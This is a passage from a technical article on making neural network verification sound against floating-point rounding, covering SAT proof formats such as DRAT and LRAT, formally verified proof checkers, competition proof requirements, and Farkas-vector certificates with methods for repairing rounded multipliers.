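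A verifier could also do all its reasoning in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard doubted that an exact MILP solver would be fast enough for whole networks, and pointed out that every step that prepares the problem for the solver would also have to be exact. A verifier that writes certificates needs less computation because it can search with rounded numbers and leave the exact work to the end, for example by repairing a rounded Farkas vector before passing it to the checker.

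### Accounting for the network's rounding

To cover the deployed network, one can calculate how far rounding could move its outputs and demand a safety margin at least that large. Suppose a neuron computes $s=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i$ and the computer gets $\hat s$ instead. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, a standard bound on the error is

$$|\hat s-s|\le\big((1+u)^n-1\big)\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i x_i|,$$

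where $u$ is $2^{-53}$ in double precision and $2^{-24}$ in single precision. The bound does not depend on the order of addition. For the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 there are only two roundings and no multiplications, so the exponent is 2 and the bound is just over 2. The actual error in the bad order is exactly 2.

Rounding errors from one layer enter the next, whose weights may amplify them, so the analysis must bound the error across the whole network. If it shows that the final output is off by at most $\delta$, and a violation means $y\ge c$, the user can ask the verifier to prove $y<c-\delta$ for the idealised network. That proof also rules out violations in the deployed network. The bound $\delta$ must hold over the whole input region, because measuring the error at a few inputs could miss where it is largest.

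An informal safety margin does not guarantee that a property remains true despite rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for pixel changes of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999. The reduction may be smaller than the error, and an attacker can scale the error up.

A valid margin can be expensive. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, includes a GPU version of DeepPoly that adds rounding terms throughout its analysis. Murray measured the percentage of test images that it both classified correctly and proved robust on five image classifiers that run in single precision:

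| Classifier | Assuming real arithmetic | Single-precision mode as shipped | Analysis in double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

In the last column, the verifier calculates in double precision but still allows for the network's single-precision rounding. Murray notes that this version slightly undercounts the error, so a fully sound one would prove no more images. The losses occur because the error bounds are too loose, and they do not show that the networks are fragile. For networks that run in double precision, ERAN allowed for rounding and still proved as many images as under real arithmetic. Running the network at higher precision would therefore solve much of the problem, but it would slow inference.

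### Verifying the rounded operations

A verifier can also build the rounding into its description of the network, instead of adding a margin at the end. Yang, Chen and Yin (2024) do this in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. Their tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network with an abstract network over real numbers, whose intervals allow for the rounding errors, and then verifies that network with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). They report better results on floating-point ReLU networks than with complete methods such as MIPVerify. However, Murray notes that the networks were only about a tenth the size of the classifiers in the table, and that the images had been shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

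Another approach is to treat the network as an ordinary computer program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Edoardo Manino and colleagues translate networks into C code and check it with general program verifiers that account for floating-point operations. Their benchmark has 912 tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. None of the eight verifiers in their results correctly proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC's best configuration proved 76 and found 86 violations, with no wrong answers, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. In one configuration, CBMC found 305 violations but also raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared between 10 and 27 false properties true, depending on the configuration, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms.

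These methods still need an accurate description of the computer that will run the network. Jia and Rinard point out that a guarantee may no longer hold if the user switches to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision, and they ask developers to state which implementations their results cover. Even standard software can depart from the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaced extremely small results with zero in both single and double precision, with no supported way to turn this off. The resulting errors are tiny, at most $2^{-126}$ per operation in single precision, but an error bound that assumes the usual rules does not cover them.

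Continental's engineers are trying to cover every order of addition at once. In February 2026 the company presented a verifier with two variants, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and described it as the only one that can bound the effect of these numerical backdoors. A publication was still in preparation.

The remaining option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot affect its output. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a number $s_0$ and weights to multiples of $s_1$. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computer's error is always less than half that spacing, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, so every implementation gets the same result. Networks for processors that only support integers already use limited sets of values. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep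 Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes the exact bit-level behaviour of such networks as an MILP. The query then describes the computation the device performs, though the solver may still round in its own calculations.

### What an exact checker can catch

A checker that uses exact arithmetic protects against rounding errors in the verifier. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the checker can represent the stored weights exactly. If the verifier has rounded a bound in the wrong direction and the proof depends on that error, an inequality will fail and the checker will reject the certificate. For example, the $\omega+1-\omega$ network has a violating input in exact arithmetic, so no valid UNSAT certificate exists for it, whatever Gurobi reports.

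The same checker would accept a proof that $2^{53}+1+1-2^{53}$ is 2, which is true in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network could still output 0 because of rounding. Exact checking does not solve this problem unless the query allows for the network's rounding, through a margin $\delta$ or a description of the rounded operations. Whatever justifies the margin or description then becomes part of the trusted base, including the assumptions about the hardware and libraries.

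For some queries, rounding errors cannot make the verified property false. The shorter proof for the toy query in the first section relies only on the signs of the numbers, and rounding never turns a negative number into a positive one. The deployed network therefore outputs 0 on any computer that follows the floating-point standard, so the property still holds.

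## How did SAT solving make its "unsatisfiable" answers checkable?

SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. They had the same problem as neural network verifiers, because an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no assignment to test. Modern solvers write down each fact they learn during the search, producing a proof in a format simple enough for a small program to check. Certificates for neural networks are modelled on these proofs.

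### Clauses, propagation and learning

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true when every clause is true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains proofs with a formula of two variables and four clauses:

$$(1)\ a\lor b\qquad (2)\ a\lor\neg b\qquad (3)\ \neg a\lor b\qquad (4)\ \neg a\lor\neg b$$

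Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Solvers rely mainly on unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause in the same way, and so on. Propagation stops when no more literals are forced or when every literal of some clause is false, which is called a conflict.

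When propagation stops without a conflict, the solver guesses a value for some variable and propagates again. After a conflict, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination, a step called clause learning. In the example, suppose the solver guesses that $a$ is false. Clause 1 forces $b$ to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the solver learns the clause $a$. This clause forces $a$ to be true without any guess, clause 3 then forces $b$ to be true, and clause 4 becomes false. A conflict that depends on no guesses means that the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver then learns the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true.

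### When may a proof add a clause?

A checker can confirm a learned clause without knowing how the solver found it. It assumes that every literal of the new clause is false and runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, no assignment can satisfy the old clauses and violate the new one, so the new clause follows from them. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. A proof of unsatisfiability is then a list of clauses that each pass the test, ending with the empty clause.

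Earlier proofs used resolution, which combines the clauses $x\lor A$ and $\neg x\lor B$ into $A\lor B$. Resolution steps are easy to check, but *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that modern solvers have difficulty producing them and also use techniques that resolution cannot express.

RUP also has a limit, because solvers sometimes add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable $x$ as an abbreviation for "$a$ and $b$", using the clauses $x\lor\neg a\lor\neg b$, $\neg x\lor a$ and $\neg x\lor b$. The original formula does not contain $x$, so it cannot imply these clauses. But a proof of unsatisfiability can still use them, because if the original formula has a solution, so does the extended one.

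The RAT rule (resolution asymmetric tautology) covers such steps. A RAT step adds a clause $C$ with one of its literals, $l$, marked as the pivot. For every existing clause $D$ that contains $\neg l$, the checker removes $\neg l$ from $D$, joins the rest to $C$, and tests the combined clause with RUP. If all the tests succeed, the checker accepts $C$.

This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the old clauses but makes $C$ false can be changed to satisfy $C$ as well by flipping the value of $l$. Only clauses that contain $\neg l$ could become false. For each such clause $D$, the combined clause was true before the flip while every literal in $C$ was false, so $D$ must contain a true literal other than $\neg l$, which keeps $D$ true after the flip.

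In the abbreviation example, the first clause has pivot $x$. No clause contains $\neg x$ yet, so there is nothing to test. The second has pivot $\neg x$, and only the first clause contains $x$. Combining the two gives $\neg x\lor a\lor\neg a\lor\neg b$, which is always true. The third works the same way. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, note that adding and removing RAT clauses can express every technique in state-of-the-art solvers.

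### What a DRAT proof records, and why checking it is slow

*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines DRAT, a format with two kinds of lines. One adds a clause by RUP or RAT, with the pivot as its first literal, and the other deletes a clause. A solver can write each clause to the file as soon as it learns it, so developers need to change very little code to support the format.

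Deletions need no check, since removing a constraint cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. They mainly save work, because solvers discard most of the clauses they learn and a checker that kept them all would have to search an ever longer list. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) examines a 491 GB certificate in which the clauses in use at any one time never exceeded 0.20 percent of all the clauses added. Deletions can also make a later RAT step valid, because the step must be checked against every remaining clause that contains the negated pivot.

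A DRAT proof leaves out how each clause leads to a conflict. The checker has to rediscover this by propagating through the whole formula, and one added clause may require thousands of propagations. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) puts the typical checking time at about twice the solving time, while *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as roughly similar. That competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking tools 45,000.

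### How hints remove the search

LRAT numbers every clause and adds a list of hints to each step. The hints are the numbers of the clauses that propagation needs, in order, ending with the clause that becomes false. The table shows the proof for the four-clause formula in both formats. In the files, 1 stands for $a$, 2 for $b$ and a minus sign for negation, and a 0 marks the end of a list.

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
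|---|---|---|
| Add clause 5, which is $a$ | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| Delete clauses 1 and 2 (optional) | `d 1 2 0`, then `d 1 -2 0` | `5 d 1 2 0` |
| Add clause 6, which is empty | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

In the first LRAT line, 5 is the number of the new clause, the 1 after it is the literal $a$, and the hints are clauses 1 and 2. The checker assumes that $a$ is false. Clause 1 then forces $b$, clause 2 is false, and the step is valid. The last line has no literals, so the checker assumes nothing. Clause 5 forces $a$, clause 3 forces $b$, and clause 4 is false. (DRAT identifies a deleted clause by its literals and LRAT by its number, so `d 1 2 0` means something different in each column.)

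A DRAT checker that reads `1 0` must find clauses 1 and 2 by itself, which is easy here but slow among a million clauses. The LRAT checker looks at the same two clauses however long the formula is. RAT steps take somewhat more work because the checker must also confirm that the hints cover every clause with the negated pivot.

Nobody has to trust the hints, so any program can supply them, including one with bugs. If the first line gave clauses 1 and 3 instead, clause 1 would force $b$, clause 3 would be true rather than false, and the checker would reject the step.

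### Where the hints come from

In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT proofs directly would slow solvers down and complicate their code. They extended DRAT-trim, the standard DRAT checker, to write an LRAT proof as it checks a DRAT one. A formally verified checker then checks the LRAT proof. DRAT-trim still does the slow search, but it no longer has to be trusted.

The solver often has the hints already, so having another program search for them wastes time. But recording them everywhere the solver adds a clause takes a lot of programming. CaDiCaL had more than 30 such places in its code. Baek and colleagues designed FRAT as an intermediate format in which hints are optional. The solver includes hints where this is easy, and a separate tool, the elaborator, finds the rest and writes an LRAT proof. A FRAT file also lists the clauses that remain at the end, which lets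 the elaborator work backwards from the empty clause and drop every clause that did not contribute to it.

They added hints to about a third of the places in CaDiCaL, starting with the ones it used most, and compared the result with the DRAT tools on 96 unsatisfiable formulas from a 2019 competition:

- The solver itself became about 6 percent slower.
- The median time for producing the LRAT proof after solving fell by 84 percent.
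- The median total time, including solving, was 53.6 percent of what it had been.
- The median peak memory was 5.4 percent of what DRAT-trim needed.

When the researchers removed all the hints from the files, the speed advantage disappeared but nearly all of the memory saving remained. The memory saving comes from the elaborator reading the proof from disk in two passes.

Newer versions of CaDiCaL write LRAT directly, Szeider notes, so a checker can read the proof while the solver is still running.

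### Checkers with a proof of their own

An LRAT checker is simple enough to prove correct in a proof assistant. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this in both Coq (now Rocq) and ACL2. They proved in Coq that for every formula and every certificate, if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable. Because this holds for every certificate, errors in the solver or in the tool that produced the hints cannot cause a false acceptance.

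Such a theorem usually covers the checker's source code, so a compiler bug could still make the compiled program incorrect. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen addressed this by writing their checker, cake_lpr, in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, which extends the guarantee to the machine code. The Isabelle proof for Peter Lammich's lrat_isa extends to LLVM's intermediate code, a stage shortly before machine code.

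Verified checkers can be fast. On a 276 MB certificate, Szeider measured 0.72 seconds of processor time for lrat_isa, 8.26 for cake_lpr and 2.77 for lrat-check, an unverified checker written in C. The comparison favours lrat_isa a little, because lrat_isa read a more compact binary version of the file. In November 2026 Philipp presented another verified checker. AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote its code and proofs. On one thread it is as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, and about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. However, it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler.

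Philipp's tests also show that a small checker can still be wrong. The unverified lrat-check accepted an empty clause that had no hints or whose hints led to no conflict, so it would accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim accepted a different kind of false proof. DRAT-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, which turned $-010$ into $-8$ and created a contradiction that was not in the formula. The verified checkers rejected all of these proofs. Developers of neural network checkers have also begun to verify their checkers, one of them in the proof assistant Imandra.

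### Competitions made proofs compulsory

The annual SAT Competition gave developers a strong incentive to make their solvers produce proofs. It required proofs in its "certified UNSAT" tracks in 2013 and accepted only the DRAT format from 2014, according to SAT Competition (2014). *SAT Competition 2016* explains that by 2016 the Main track counted an unsatisfiable formula as solved only if DRAT-trim accepted the proof.

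The 2020 SAT Competition added a second proof check with cake_lpr. In *SAT Competition 2020*, Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) report that four of the 64 submitted solvers lost their place in the Main track because of invalid proofs. DRAT-trim never accepted a proof that cake_lpr rejected, but when cake_lpr ran out of time or memory, the organisers relied on DRAT-trim alone.

The rule still applied in 2026. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* states that an incorrect proof leads to disqualification. Its *Output Format* lists several verified checkers that entrants could choose from. One of them, CakePB, works with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which are more general than clauses. Under rules like these, the neural network tool SobolBox would have received no credit for the UNSAT answers it guesses from sampled inputs.

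Solvers that run on many processors are exempt from the proof requirement. They exchange learned clauses while they run, which makes it hard to write one ordered proof. However, the Karlsruhe research group that develops Mallob, the winner of the 2026 Parallel track, also entered a version that checks its proofs in real time, according to the group's post *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026). That version was much less efficient at solving its formulas, but it also used a different underlying solver, so checking may account for only part of the difference. The group's *FMCAD'26* (SAtRes, 2026) announces a formally verified version of real-time checking that adds less than 20 percent to the running time of the unverified version.

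### A proof of 200 terabytes

The best-known test of these methods is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can divide the whole numbers into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. Proving that it is possible takes only an example, which a computer can check in a second, but the impossibility result is an "unsatisfiable" answer.

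The formula has a variable $x_i$ for each number $i$, which is true if $i$ belongs to the first part. Each triple gives two clauses that prevent its three numbers from all being in the same part. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are $x_3\lor x_4\lor x_5$ and $\neg x_3\lor\neg x_4\lor\neg x_5$. After simplification, the formula had only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

No solver could handle this formula in one piece, so the researchers divided it into a million cases by fixing the values of some variables. They call the method cube-and-conquer, where a cube is the list of fixed values that defines a case. The full proof has three sections. The first justifies the simplifications, including the assumption that 2,520 is in the first of the two parts. This assumption doesn't affect whether a solution exists, because the parts are interchangeable. The second section refutes each of the million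 cases. The third proves that the cases cover every possible assignment, since a missing case could contain a solution.

Dividing and solving took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processor cores, and checking took about 16,000. The DRAT proofs filled almost 200 terabytes, and still 14 terabytes after compression, so the team published a 68 GB file that lists only the cases. Anyone could use it to recreate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and then check them. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to this file no longer worked.

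The original check used DRAT-trim, which is unverified. Later the same year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a second check of all million cases with a verified program, using GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT without RAT steps. Adding hints expanded the proofs from 175 to 389 terabytes. Checking took 2,608 processor days, compared with 508 for solving, so a slow checker can take longer than the solver even with hints. GRIT could not express the simplifications, but Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked them with LRAT. Their Coq checker took 8 minutes and 25 seconds. The ACL2 checker validated the same steps in less than 9 seconds, though it did not yet compare the resulting formula with the intended one.

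Storage remains a problem for the hardest formulas. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest certificates at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. One remedy is to read the proof as the solver writes it, without storing it. Szeider's tool does this and turns the result into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. It processed 174 terabytes of proofs this way for a problem about hexagons, and every check succeeded. However, Szeider does not claim the final theorem, because an early version of the tool recorded the separate runs in a way that made them logically inconsistent with one another. Because the proofs are not saved, anyone who wants to repeat the check must also repeat the solving.

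### What carries over to neural networks

Much of this design suits neural network verifiers. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive splits a query much as a cube splits a formula, and the certificate must likewise refute every case and show that none is missing. A verifier could also learn clauses. For example, if it finds that two ReLUs can never both be active, it can record this once and use it in every branch. As in SAT solving, the user needs to trust only the checker.

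But clauses alone are not enough, because most of the reasoning about a network is arithmetic. In the toy query from the first section, let $p$ mean that the first ReLU is active. The verifier can establish the clause $p$ from the bounds on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but unit propagation cannot, because it does not use those bounds. Networks that encode logical formulas, like those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, are an exception, and a checker can replay an LRAT proof for them.

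The RAT rule can become unsound when variables stand for statements about numbers. Suppose $p$ means $x>0$, $q$ means $x>1$, and the formula is just $q$, which $x=2$ satisfies. No clause contains $p$, so RAT allows the proof to add $\neg p$. But $x>1$ implies $x>0$, so the proof reaches a contradiction from a satisfiable formula. The argument for RAT assumes that one variable can be flipped without affecting the others, which fails here because $p$ and $q$ both depend on $x$.

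Philipp's certificates for z3, a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic, show one way to combine the two in a proof. They keep LRAT-style hints for the logical steps but leave out RAT. An arithmetic step adds a clause along with a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities involved into an impossible one. A checker for these steps must therefore calculate with exact fractions, whereas an LRAT checker only compares whole numbers.

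## What proves that a set of linear constraints has no solution?

A list of multipliers, one for each constraint, proves that the set has no solution if multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a false statement. For example, no two numbers satisfy $x+y\le 1$, $x\ge 1$ and $y\ge 1$. The last two constraints can be written as $-x\le -1$ and $-y\le -1$. With every multiplier equal to 1, the three constraints then add up to $0\le -1$. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these have no solution.

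A verifier closes a leaf of its proof tree when the linear constraints there contradict each other, so a certificate can store one list of multipliers per leaf. But solvers usually compute the multipliers in floating-point arithmetic, and a rounded list may no longer prove the contradiction.

### Farkas' lemma for a network

At a leaf, the verifier has linear equations, such as $b_1=x_1-x_2$, and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Isac and colleagues collect the variables in a vector $V$ and write the equations as $A\cdot V=0$ and the bounds as $l\le V\le u$. (A constant, such as a neuron's bias, becomes an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal.) In their version of the lemma, exactly one of these statements is true:

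- Some $V$ satisfies both $A\cdot V=0$ and $l\le V\le u$.
- Some vector $w$ makes $w^{T}\!A V$ negative for every $V$ with $l\le V\le u$.

The vector $w$ is the Farkas vector. It has one multiplier for each equation, and the simplex method can build it during the search.

A checker relies only on the fact that the two statements cannot both be true, which is easy to prove. If $V$ satisfies the equations $AV=0$, then $w^{T}\!AV=0$. But $w$ makes this expression negative for every $V$ within the bounds, so no such $V$ satisfies the equations.

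To test a given $w$, the checker computes the coefficients $c=w^{T}\!A$ and then the largest value that $c\cdot V$ can take. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes most at its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient at its lower bound, so the maximum is

$$\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,u_j+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,l_j.$$

If this is negative, the leaf has no solution.

The other half of the lemma says that a suitable $w$ always exists when there is no solution. The vectors $AV$ for all $V$ within the bounds form a closed convex shape. If that shape does not contain 0, a plane separates it from 0, and a vector perpendicular to the plane can be used as $w$. If this half were false, some leaves would have no certificate, but every certificate that passed the test would still be correct. A formally verified checker therefore needs a machine-checked proof of only the easy half.

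### A proof for one leaf

In the toy query from the first section, consider the leaf where both ReLUs are active, so that $f_1=b_1$ and $f_2=b_2$. Isac and colleagues give five equations for it and the Farkas vector $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$:

| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $x_1-x_2-b_1=0$ | $-2$ |
| $-b_2-2f_1=0$ | $1$ |
| $f_2-y=0$ | $0$ |
| $b_1-f_1=0$ | $-2$ |
| $b_2-f_2=0$ | $0$ |

The bounds are $x_1\in[2,3]$ and $x_2\in[-1,1]$, with $b_1$, $b_2$ and $f_1$ in $[0,0.5]$ and $f_2$ and $y$ in $[0.25,0.5]$. When the checker multiplies and adds, $b_1$ and $f_1$ cancel, which leaves

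$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2=0.$$

The left side is largest when $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ and $b_2=0$, and its value there is $-4+2-0=-2$. It can never reach 0, so the leaf is impossible.

Now suppose that rounding has changed the fourth multiplier to $-2.001$. The terms $b_1$ and $f_1$ no longer cancel, and the left side becomes

$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2-0.001\,b_1+0.001\,f_1.$$

Since $b_1$ and $f_1$ lie between 0 and 0.5, the new terms add at most 0.0005. The maximum is $-1.9995$, which is still negative, so the rounded vector is also a valid proof. Any fourth multiplier strictly between $-6$ and 2 would work. A different vector, $(-1,0,0,0,0)$, also proves that the leaf has no solution, with a maximum of $-0.5$. The checker therefore does not need the exact vector the solver was trying to compute.

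### Why the multipliers need not be optimal

Linear programming duality explains this tolerance. Suppose we want an upper bound on some linear expression $g\cdot V$ at a leaf. Because $AV=0$ for every solution, adding $w^{T}\!AV$ to the expression changes nothing:

$$g\cdot V=(g+A^{T}w)\cdot V.$$

For any $w$, the largest value of the right side within the bounds is therefore an upper bound on $g\cdot V$, a fact called weak duality. The dual of the original linear program is the problem of finding the $w$ that gives the smallest upper bound. If the original problem has a solution, this smallest bound equals its maximum, which is called strong duality.

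For example, let $g\cdot V = b_2$. The vector $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$ gives $b_2\le -2$, and the rounded vector gives $b_2\le -1.9995$. The second bound is slightly weaker, but both contradict $b_2\ge 0$. A Farkas vector is the special case $g=0$, in which the multipliers give the false inequality $0\le c$ for some negative number $c$.

When the constraints are inequalities $Av\le b$, their multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) uses such combinations of constraints as the basic step in certificates for integer programs. It also notes that rational multipliers are enough if all the constraints have rational coefficients. A network's stored weights are rational, so exact certificates exist and can be written to a file.

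### When rounding destroys a proof

Rounding matters when the margin is small. Suppose the lower bound of $x_1$ in the toy leaf is 1.0001 instead of 2. The original vector now gives a maximum of $-2.0002+2=-0.0002$, so it still proves that the leaf has no solution. With the multiplier $-2.001$, the extra 0.0005 raises the maximum to $+0.0003$, and the proof fails even though the leaf still has no solution.

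Missing bounds are a more serious problem. The upper limits of 0.5 on $b_1$ and $f_1$ are additions to the original query. Without them, the exact vector still works because $b_1$ and $f_1$ cancel, but the rounded vector leaves the term $0.001\,f_1$. If $f_1$ has no upper bound, this term can be arbitrarily large, and even an error of $10^{-15}$ would invalidate the proof. A verifier can avoid this by deriving a bound from the input region. Here, interval arithmetic gives $f_1\le 4$, and the maximum becomes $-1.996$.

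Some certificate formats require terms to cancel exactly. Consider the constraints $3x\le 1$ and $x\ge\frac12$. Multiplying the first by $\frac13$ and adding $-x\le-\frac12$ gives $0\le-\frac16$. But double precision cannot represent $\frac13$, and three times the nearest number is $1-2^{-54}$. The exact sum is then approximately

$$-2^{-54}x\le-\tfrac16,$$

which is true for any $x$ above about $3\times10^{15}$. A checker that demands a coefficient of exactly 0 must reject this certificate. A checker that also knows an ordinary upper bound, say $x\le 10$, can accept it. In this example, one could also multiply everything by 3 and use the whole numbers 1 and 3.

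*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) notes that when a problem contains equations, floating-point numbers often cannot represent a certificate exactly, but it is enough to compute a small interval guaranteed to contain one.

### Using the bounds to absorb errors

The remedy that takes the least computation is to keep the rounded vector and evaluate it in exact arithmetic. Floating-point numbers are fractions, so the checker can compute the maximum without rounding. If some terms fail to cancel, the bounds on the variables limit how much those terms can contribute.

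Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed in 2004 how to do this without exact fractions. Suppose we want a lower bound on $g\cdot x$, where $Ax\ge b$ and $l\le x\le u$, and a solver has returned approximate multipliers $y\ge 0$. Let $r=g-A^{T}y$ be what is left over. Then

$$g\cdot x=y^{T}\!Ax+r\cdot x\;\ge\; y^{T}b+\sum_{r_j>0}r_j\,l_j+\sum_{r_j<0}r_j\,u_j.$$

The program computes each $r_j$ twice, rounding once down and once up, and always uses the less favourable value, so the resulting bound is safe. This takes little longer than an ordinary calculation. An error of $10^{-12}$ in one coefficient weakens the bound by at most $10^{-9}$ if that variable stays between $-1000$ and $1000$. Finding a positive lower bound with $g=0$ proves that the constraints have no solution.

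In *Rigorous lower and upper bounds in linear programming*, Jansson (2004) developed a related method that also works when the coefficients are known only to lie in intervals. Keil's slides, *Verified Linear Programming*, explain that the two methods are the same if every variable has finite lower and upper bounds. If a variable has only one finite bound, its leftover coefficient must have the sign that lets the method use that bound. If it has no finite bound, the leftover coefficient must be exactly zero for some multipliers within the computed intervals.

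The technique is still in use. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes how the exact mode of the solver SCIP combines constraints with directed rounding to learn valid new constraints from infeasible branches. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider class of optimisation problems, using a bound on the size of the solution to limit the effect of every rounding error.

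### Mistakes in the repair itself

These formulas are short, but their signs are easy to get wrong. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina published. Dozens of later works had cited Neumaier and Shcherbina's article without reporting the errors. Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only because their branch-and-bound program produced contradictory results. On a small investment problem with a true minimum of $-18{,}000$, the published scheme gave a lower bound of $-3{,}022.57$, which is wrong because it is above the minimum. The corrected scheme gave $-18{,}962.81$.

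*Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Steffy and Wolter, contains a similar slip. Its formula swaps the corrections for positive and negative errors. Suppose we want an upper bound on $x$, where $0\le x\le 1$, and all the multipliers start at zero. The printed formula gives 0, but $x$ can be 1. Swapping the corrections back gives the right answer. The slip may be in the text but not in their software.

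The verifier should therefore do the repair, which keeps the repair code outside the trusted base. The checker still has to compute the maximum of $c\cdot V$ correctly, but that takes only a few lines of exact arithmetic.

### Finding an exact vector

If the bounds cannot absorb the error, the verifier needs better multipliers. One option is to guess the exact fractions that the rounded numbers approximate. A continued fraction expresses a number as a whole number plus one over another such expression, and stopping early gives a close fraction with a small denominator. For example, $0.2857142857$ is almost exactly $1/(3+\frac12)$, which suggests $\frac27$. A wrong guess does no harm because the guessed multipliers still have to pass the exact test.

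Another option is to solve the linear program exactly, although not every step has to use fractions. The simplex method ends with a basis, which is the choice of basic variables in its tableau. Steffy and Wolter point out that a floating-point solver often finds the right basis even when its numbers are slightly wrong. An exact solver can use that basis and compute the corresponding values by solving one system of equations in fractions.

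Iterative refinement gets exact or nearly exact values by repeatedly correcting a floating-point solution. Suppose a solver with two digits of precision solves $3x=1$ and returns $x=0.33$. The exact error is $1-0.99=0.01$. Multiplying it by 100 gives a new problem, $3d=1$, which the same solver can answer with $d=0.33$. Adding $d/100$ to the first answer gives $0.3333$, and each further round adds two more digits. For a linear program, the solver scales up and corrects constraint violations in the same way.

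Steffy and Wolter's own method, project-and-shift, is for problems where some variables lack finite bounds. It changes the approximate multipliers so that the equations balance exactly, which may make some of them negative. It then moves them towards a known exact solution whose relevant multipliers are positive, until none is negative. The slow preparation happens once, before branching starts, and every branch can reuse the result. The conditions for this method held for 57 of their 59 test problems, whereas only 28 had finite bounds on every variable.

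One can also give the failed leaf to a different solver. In the ACAS Xu experiments of Isac and colleagues, Marabou wrote proofs for more than 1.46 million leaves, and their checker could not derive a contradiction from 77 of them. They passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver (one that combines logic with theories such as arithmetic). SMT solvers usually calculate in exact fractions throughout, according to *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021), which makes them slow on large problems. But these leaves were small, and cvc5 proved each of them UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even though its vectors were faulty.

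### How often each repair is enough

The most detailed measurements come from ordinary integer programs. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, ran SCIP in floating-point arithmetic and then checked its decision at every leaf, trying the cheapest method first. They used 57 easy problems and 50 that earlier researchers had selected for their numerical difficulty. The leaves include those that SCIP closed because of a bound or a solution, as well as the infeasible ones. The table shows the percentage of leaves that each method settled:

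| Problems | Leaves | Floating point, including safe bounds | Nearby fractions | Exact values from the basis | Exact linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all | 19,952,937 | 93.76 | 2.93 | 0.46 | 2.85 |
| Easy, with unbounded variables | 424,881 | 65.18 | 0.15 | 4.78 | 29.89 |
| Difficult, all | 8,389,838 | 99.69 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
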